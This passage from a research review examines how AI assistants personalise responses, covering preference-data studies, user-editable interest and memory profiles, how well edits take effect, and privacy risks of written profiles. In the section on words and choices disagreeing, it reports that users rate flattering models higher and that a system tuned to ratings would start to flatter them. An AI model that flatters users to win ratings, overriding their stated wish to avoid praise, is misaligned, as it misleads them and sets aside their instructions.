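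Preference data is commonly split into training and test sets by pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) calls this "standard preference pair splitting" and keeps each user's data together only in the experiment where leaked preferences would matter. A test of personalisation needs some of the user's history, so holding out whole conversations is better.

But repeated questions can't be the full explanation, because the model with past choices in its prompt had access to the same overlapping pairs and scored only 54.8%. EXACT may have benefited more because it looks for the most similar earlier question, but nobody has rerun it without the overlap.

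EXACT's test is also small, with a margin of error of around eight points either way, whereas Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested 1,307 people. But their pooled model had information about which of the 21 models wrote each response, an advantage that an assistant comparing two of its own drafts lacks.

Other PRISM results differ because researchers selected different pairs. For their benchmark, Ryan and colleagues removed pairs that the user had rated almost equally, kept questions that seemed suited to personalisation, and then kept only pairs on which five judge models disagreed. This filtering makes the test harder for a pooled model and leaves more room for personal information to help. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also included easy pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as those where one response broke off mid-sentence. Personal statements may therefore help more with contested pairs than their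 average benefit suggests.

Finally, a method can predict ratings better without predicting choices better. Raj adjusted a pooled model's score r for each person with

rating = α × r + β

where α reflects how widely the person spreads her ratings and β how generous she is. Suppose two responses have pooled scores of 2 and 1. A user with α = 10 and β = 40 would rate them 60 and 50, and one with α = 5 and β = 70 would rate them 80 and 75. Both prefer the first response. The adjustment reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% and left the accuracy on pairs unchanged, as it must whenever α is positive. Chen, Zheng and Zhu saw something similar, since personal weights reduced the error in predicted ratings but did not improve the predicted order.

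### Two years later, with the same people

A model can predict a user's old ratings without producing new responses that the user likes. *PRISM-X* tested how well models please users with new responses by inviting 530 of the original participants back in 2025. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Chosen as the best first response |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled choices, plus the participant's own | 31.8% |
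| Trained on pooled choices only | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Prompted with a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement over the generic model came from training on other people's choices. After full conversations, participants rated the individually trained model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled model. This supports the finding that personal information adds little, although the individually trained model stored each person's preferences as numbers, not statements.

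The result for written descriptions looks worse than it is. Half of these participants had a model that was given only their demographics, and the others had one that was given a profile GPT-4o wrote from their demographics, stated preferences and past choices. Both kinds of prompt led to shorter responses, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the generic model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, *PRISM-X* found that the prompted models no longer did significantly worse than the generic one in choices and rankings, so participants seem to have penalised them mainly for being brief.

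The study also shows that people can endorse a description that predicts only some of their choices. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. GPT-4o then used each person's description, values and demographics to predict how that person would rank the four conversations. Its rankings agreed with the participant's on about 61% of pairs. The study did not test a version without the personal description, so it cannot show how much of this agreement came from the description and how much from the general quality of the conversations.

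Even an ideal list of statements would fall short of 100% agreement, because people are not fully consistent. When the researchers converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same session, the two agreed on only about 79% of pairs.

### Readers and their stated tastes

Tastes in fiction might be easier to predict, since readers disagree more about fiction. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then showed each of them 100 pairs of short literary passages and asked which passage they preferred. People who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

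| Information about the reader | Accuracy on the reader's choices |
|---|---|
| Five past choices, read by o4-mini | about 56% |
| The same, plus survey answers and demographics | 59.2% |
| Survey answers and demographics only, read by o4-mini | 61.4% |
| A written persona based on 90 past choices | 61.4% |
| A simple statistical model trained on 90 past choices | about 62% |
| A language model trained on 90 past choices | 75.7% |

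The o4-mini model therefore predicted readers' choices about as well from what they said about themselves as from a persona inferred from 90 of their choices. Giving it both did not improve its predictions. But the researchers did not measure how well o4-mini would predict individual choices with no information about the reader, so part of the 61.4% may reflect passages that most readers like.

The 75.7% accuracy suggests that people's choices contain much more information than their stated tastes, but the figure is probably inflated. The researchers tested the model after each of ten rounds of training, using test sets of only ten pairs, and kept its best result. If a model with a true accuracy of 62% took ten independent tests of this size, its best score would average about 84%. The rounds were not independent, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of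 the gap. The simple statistical model, whose score was not picked from several results, did about as well as the survey.

The survey asked mostly about reading habits and broad qualities, such as whether a text is "thought provoking". One group of nine readers favoured suspense in their choices, and all nine had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers. Genre is easier to identify in a passage than whether it is "thought provoking", so this result is consistent with the case for concrete wording, but nine people are too few to establish it.

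### When words and choices disagree

A statement that fails to predict a user's choices may still be worth keeping. In *PRISM-X*, participants gave higher ratings to more flattering and agreeable models, even after adjusting for length. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with 2.25 more rating points. Some of these people would presumably say, like Ines, that they don't want praise. A system that kept only the statements that predicted their ratings would drop "Leave out praise" and start to flatter them. The researchers warn that people may reward traits in the short term that leave them worse off in the long term.

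The right response depends on where the statement came from. If a model inferred "Leave out praise" from Ines's choices, later choices that contradict it are a good reason to revise it. If she wrote it herself, it is an instruction, and she may want the assistant to follow it because she knows flattery sways her. The system could keep following her instruction, record separately what her choices suggest, and ask her about the difference.

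## Are separate statements easier for people to inspect and correct?

People can probably inspect and correct a list of statements more easily than a paragraph, but none of the studies that come closest to testing this gave people the same profile in both forms. The usual argument for lists combines four claims:

- A user can tell whether a statement is true of her.
- She can find a wrong statement quickly.
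- Changing it alters only the behaviour she wants to change.
- The correction makes later predictions more accurate.

Researchers have mostly tested whether people recognise statements as true and whether edits take effect. There is much less evidence that people find errors quickly or that their corrections improve predictions.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue in *PREDICT* that separate components are easier to add, remove or modify. Their paper on PROSE argues that users can view and change the inferred preferences. Neither paper tests these claims with users. The 16 people in the PROSE evaluation compared finished texts and did not edit any preferences. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation*, a 2024 survey, cautiously describes editable profiles as empowering users "in principle".

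### Can people tell whether a statement is true of them?

The largest test comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers what Instagram and Facebook users are interested in and shows them some of these interests as short labels. A user can remove "Reality TV", for example, or add "Painting". When 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they judged about 88.5% accurate.

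In 41% of rejections, the user had viewed the kind of content described but was not personally interested in it. In another 29% the interest was a passing one, and in 21% the content did not interest the user at all. Checking the statements against the user's history would miss many of these errors, because the videos are in the history and only the user knows whether she watched them for someone else.

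People can judge topics fairly easily. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* used a system called GUM to test broader propositions, such as that someone is likely a frequent traveller. The researchers converted GUM's confidence in each proposition to a scale from 0 to 1. In one study, 18 people let GUM read their last 200 emails. In another, five people let it learn from five days of screenshots from their computers.

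The researchers evaluated the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Lower Brier scores are better. At a confidence of 0.8, a true proposition contributes 0.04 to the average and a false one 0.64.

| | Emails | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 5 |
| Propositions judged correct | 76% | 79% |
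| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Brier score if every proposition had the same confidence, equal to the share correct | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The researchers describe GUM as well calibrated, but the last row shows that its confidence scores for emails did little better than using one fixed number for every proposition. For screenshots, they did worse than giving every proposition a confidence of 50%, which would score 0.25. Most of the error came from low confidence in propositions that were true. The researchers consider this safer than overconfidence, but it makes the scores less useful for deciding which statements a user should check first.

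High approval also doesn't show that a statement is informative. Two simpler versions of GUM were about as accurate as the full one, at 73% and 74%, although participants preferred the full version's propositions when they compared them. Statements can seem accurate because they fit almost anyone, as horoscopes do to many readers. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that students had rated their personality sketches as highly accurate, although he had given every student the same text. Neither Guo and colleagues nor the GUM researchers report mixing in statements written about other people, which would have shown how many statements users accept because they are generic.

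### Accepting a statement without checking it

A user may also approve a statement without noticing that the system interprets it differently. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem with Attrify, a system that turns a vague quality such as "originality" into a program that scores essays. Attrify estimates how many meanings a description could have and asks the user questions if there are too many. Otherwise it proposes a measure, explains how it works, and lets the user accept it, reject it or ask for changes.

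In the main study, 32 people spent 15 minutes with Attrify and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat model that could write the same kind of program. They felt in control with both, and their perceived control, ownership and ability to express what they meant did not differ significantly between the two. They accepted 88% of Attrify's measures and 91% of the chat model's.

The researchers then ran the programs on 200 essays. Most programs (63%) used fixed lists of words, and 38% scored more than half the essays zero. A zero can be correct, since many essays may lack the quality being measured. But Holter and colleagues had expected people to reject more of the chat model's measures, because it made more guesses about what people meant. They suspect that people relied too much on the system's suggestions, and they warn that recognising an attribute as relevant is different from checking that a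 program measures it. They did not test how carefully participants examined the measures.

A preference list can have the same problem. Ines may approve "Give concrete figures" because it describes her well. If the judge model counts any number as a concrete figure, a response that promises "3 easy steps" passes, and she can't see this from the wording. Showing her which responses pass would help but might not be enough. Attrify's users could see the scores beside the essays, and 16 of them answered "not applicable" when asked whether they could correct mismatches between the measures and what they meant.

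People also tended to accept measures that repeated one another. Participants had an average of 2.1 near-duplicates each with the chat model and 0.8 with Attrify. In a preference list, such duplicates could make a system count one preference twice.

The system's wording can also influence what users ask for. One participant, who judged essays by their honesty, complained that Attrify "kept pulling me back to facts and structure". Another said it got stuck on whether a story should leave loose ends, a question the participant did not care about. A system that proposes preferences can similarly favour those that are easy to put into words or check.

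### Finding the wrong statement

None of these studies timed people as they looked for a wrong statement or counted how many they missed. The users in Guo and colleagues' study rated each of their interests individually, so they probably paid more attention than most people give to a settings page.

This matters more as the list gets longer. If each statement has an 88.5% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, a list of four has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. A list of 18, about as many as each user rated in Meta's review, has an 89% chance and contains about two errors on average. Ines can read four statements quickly, but she might only skim 18.

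A system can shorten the list by showing only well-supported statements, but it then leaves out more true ones. Guo and colleagues tested this against a reference profile written by a language model. Requiring at least three supporting events for each interest raised the share of listed interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that appeared on the list from 46.2% to 28.7%. The user then has fewer errors to find but more missing interests to add, and people may find it harder to notice a missing interest than to reject a wrong one.

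A very short profile can also make editing less effective. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) reports that adding a preference changed the recommendations only after longer profiles were allowed. This may not apply to current models, since the recommender was from 2024, but it suggests that a profile short enough for people to read can be too short for the system to respond to their edits.

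Users can inspect only what the system shows them. Claude lets users view and edit its memory by topic. ChatGPT shows an editable summary of its memory, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything. Meta's system shows only the highest-ranked interests from a larger set. If the display leaves something out, a user who corrects every visible mistake may still get responses or recommendations based on it.

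### Does an edit change only what it should?

Editing a statement can work only if the model responds to what the words mean. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with their value profiles. For each question, they had their model predict the answer under 100 profiles, then picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then gave Gemini both profiles and asked it to match each one to its prediction.

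One question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The model gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that emphasised individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% with one that emphasised the collective good. Gemini matched the profiles correctly 80% of the time for choices between chatbot responses and 90% to 96% of the time on the other five datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

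This shows that the predictions usually change in a direction that makes sense. But the researchers selected the largest differences, swapped whole profiles and had a language model do the matching. They did not test whether a person could change one line without changing the model's other predictions. They leave two studies to future work, one asking people how well the profiles represent them and one examining what happens when values in a profile conflict.

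Recommender systems offer more direct tests of editing. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) describes LACE, a 2023 system in which users select or deselect concepts in their profile. *TEARS* (2024) instead uses a written summary and simulates three uses of it: correcting a serious error, making a small adjustment, and giving an instruction for a particular occasion. The LACE profile resembles a list and the TEARS summary is a paragraph, but the systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which form is easier to edit.

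In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested more precise edits to written profiles. A language model rewrote each profile to add or remove one attribute, such as a colour or a film genre, and leave the rest unchanged. Two judge models rated more than 98% of the edits to clothing colours and categories as preserving the rest of the profile.

Being able to ask an assistant for edits weakens one argument for lists. Ines doesn't need to rewrite her persona paragraph by hand to change her length limit, because she can ask the assistant to do it. But to be sure it changed nothing else, she would have to compare the two versions. If she edits one line of a list, she can see that the other lines are the same.

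Even when the text of the other preferences stays the same, their effects may not. Öncel and colleagues measured the effect of an edit as

share of the top 20 recommendations with the attribute after the edit − share before the edit

For films, this was negative when they removed a genre and positive when they added one, and the effects were larger than in TEARS. But the formula measures only the edited attribute, and other attributes may change with it. About 1,200 films in their dataset are both romances and dramas, so a user who removes "drama" will probably lose some romances as well. Similarly, if Ines lowers her length limit, she may lose background and detail that she wanted to keep.

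A clear edit can also have the wrong effect or none. When the researchers changed "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror", the share of horror films fell consistently only if the recommender had been trained on profiles that included dislikes. Language models that follow statements as instructions may handle dislikes better than this recommender, which converts the profile into numbers. But a user can't tell from the wording whether an edit will work.

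In a list, a new statement can conflict with an old one. Suppose Ines adds "Explain your reasoning in full" without removing "Keep the response under 150 words". Holter and colleagues had people rate how open a description was to interpretation, from 1 to 5, as a conversation added details. In conversations that ended up contradicting an earlier detail, the average rating first fell from 3.02 to 2.00 as details were added, but the contradiction raised it to 3.53. A conflicting edit can therefore make what the user wants less clear than it was before she explained anything.

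A system could compare each new statement with the existing ones and ask the user about any conflict. It should also check that deleting a statement has no side effects, since the order of the remaining statements can affect the model's responses.

### Making a correction last

Deleting a statement doesn't delete the evidence that led to it. If Ines removes "Leave out praise" while the system keeps her six choices, it may infer the same statement again when it next updates her profile. Guo and colleagues prevent this by storing users' additions and removals separately from the model's inferences. The user's version takes priority until she changes it.

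The system also has to act on the edit. On the day Instagram users added new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so for randomly chosen groups of users, the researchers turned off the parts of the system that respond to added interests. With all of these parts off, the share of new interests that received a matching video fell by 33.5 percentage points, on a slightly different measure. Of that drop, 13.7 points came from turning off the part that finds suitable videos, 11.1 from the part that reserves places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from the part that raises the videos' ranking. This breakdown depends on the order in which the researchers turned the parts off.

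Removing an interest completely was harder. The existing filter let some unwanted videos through, and adding another filter that demoted videos similar to a removed interest made such interests reappear 11.8% less often.

A system can also overreact to a new interest by promoting every video that matches it, which may crowd out the user's other interests. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by tracking in real time how much of each interest a user had recently seen. This lowered their measure of days with too much of one interest by 15.4% compared with daily tracking and the previous settings. An assistant could similarly overreact to "Use more examples" by putting three examples in every answer.

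### Do corrections improve predictions?

An edit can take effect without making the system's predictions more accurate. The most direct evidence that edits help comes from a small study of scientific search, *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024). Two computer scientists edited user profiles while working through 45 queries, and the edits improved the search results. Both were expert annotators, and the researchers did not test whether the interface was easy to use or whether people trusted it.

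Meta's results with ordinary users are mixed. For users who had added at least one interest, the table compares videos that matched an added interest with other recommended videos.

| Measure | Matching videos | Other recommended videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Positive responses in the content controls for each negative one | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more often | — |
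| Viewing time | 10% less | — |

Users liked the matching videos more often but also skipped them more often and watched them for less time. They may have pressed "like" partly to teach the system about their new interest, or the system may have had too little information about that interest to choose good videos. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of videos could differ in other ways. Still, it shows that whether an edit helped can depend on the measure.

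The profile a user approves of may not be the one that best predicts her choices. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which people's ratings of how well a profile represented them correlated only weakly with the quality of the recommendations. People have limited knowledge of what drives their choices, so some of their corrections will make predictions worse, even if the assistant should still follow them as instructions.

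### Privacy

Users can find and delete a sensitive inference when it appears in a written list. In the email study, participants reviewed 180 propositions from the full version of GUM and flagged seven as privacy violations. One participant was surprised that GUM had named friends, and another found that it had treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests. If a profile made only of numbers contained the same mistake, the user would have no way to find it.

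The list also states the inference explicitly. GUM wrote, correctly, that one participant was unhappy with their job. An employer or a thief would need effort to learn this from thousands of emails, but could read it on a list in seconds. Written profiles are useful because they are portable, but this also makes them more dangerous if they leak. Even a participant who agreed with GUM's description found it "kind of weird seeing this in writing".

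People disagreed about whether they wanted to see such statements. One of the five participants in the screenshot study felt validated when GUM identified the stress that unread emails caused. Another found the propositions judgmental, and a third wanted to hide the ones about ability even if they were true. GUM's Memory page lets users edit, delete and add propositions. The researchers evaluated the propositions and the assistant's suggestions but didn't evaluate the editing.

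GUM has a filter meant to block private information before it becomes a proposition. A language model identifies what the information is, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then compares this with what the user normally shares. The filter sometimes let GUM record a sensitive subject because one participant had discussed it with other people. That participant wanted stricter rules and a way to inspect the filter itself.

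Deleting a statement protects the user only partly, because the emails behind it may still exist and another model can draw the same conclusion from them. GUM also keeps propositions after their confidence has fallen to zero, unless the user deletes them. The researchers do this for transparency, and searches leave these propositions out by default. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that developers should use their methods only with users' explicit consent.

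Systems can also record less. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people describe their own values and choose what to reveal. They also propose shared profiles, so that the system needs to store only which group a person belongs to. But group membership can be revealing too, and some of the groups closely matched political ideology.

An advantage of attribute-level statements is that they can record what a user wants without recording why. A persona paragraph might explain that Ines prefers cheap solutions because she is worried about paying her suppliers, whereas a list needs only "Suggest the cheapest option first". Someone who reads that line may still guess that she is short of money, but the system has not recorded it as a fact about her.
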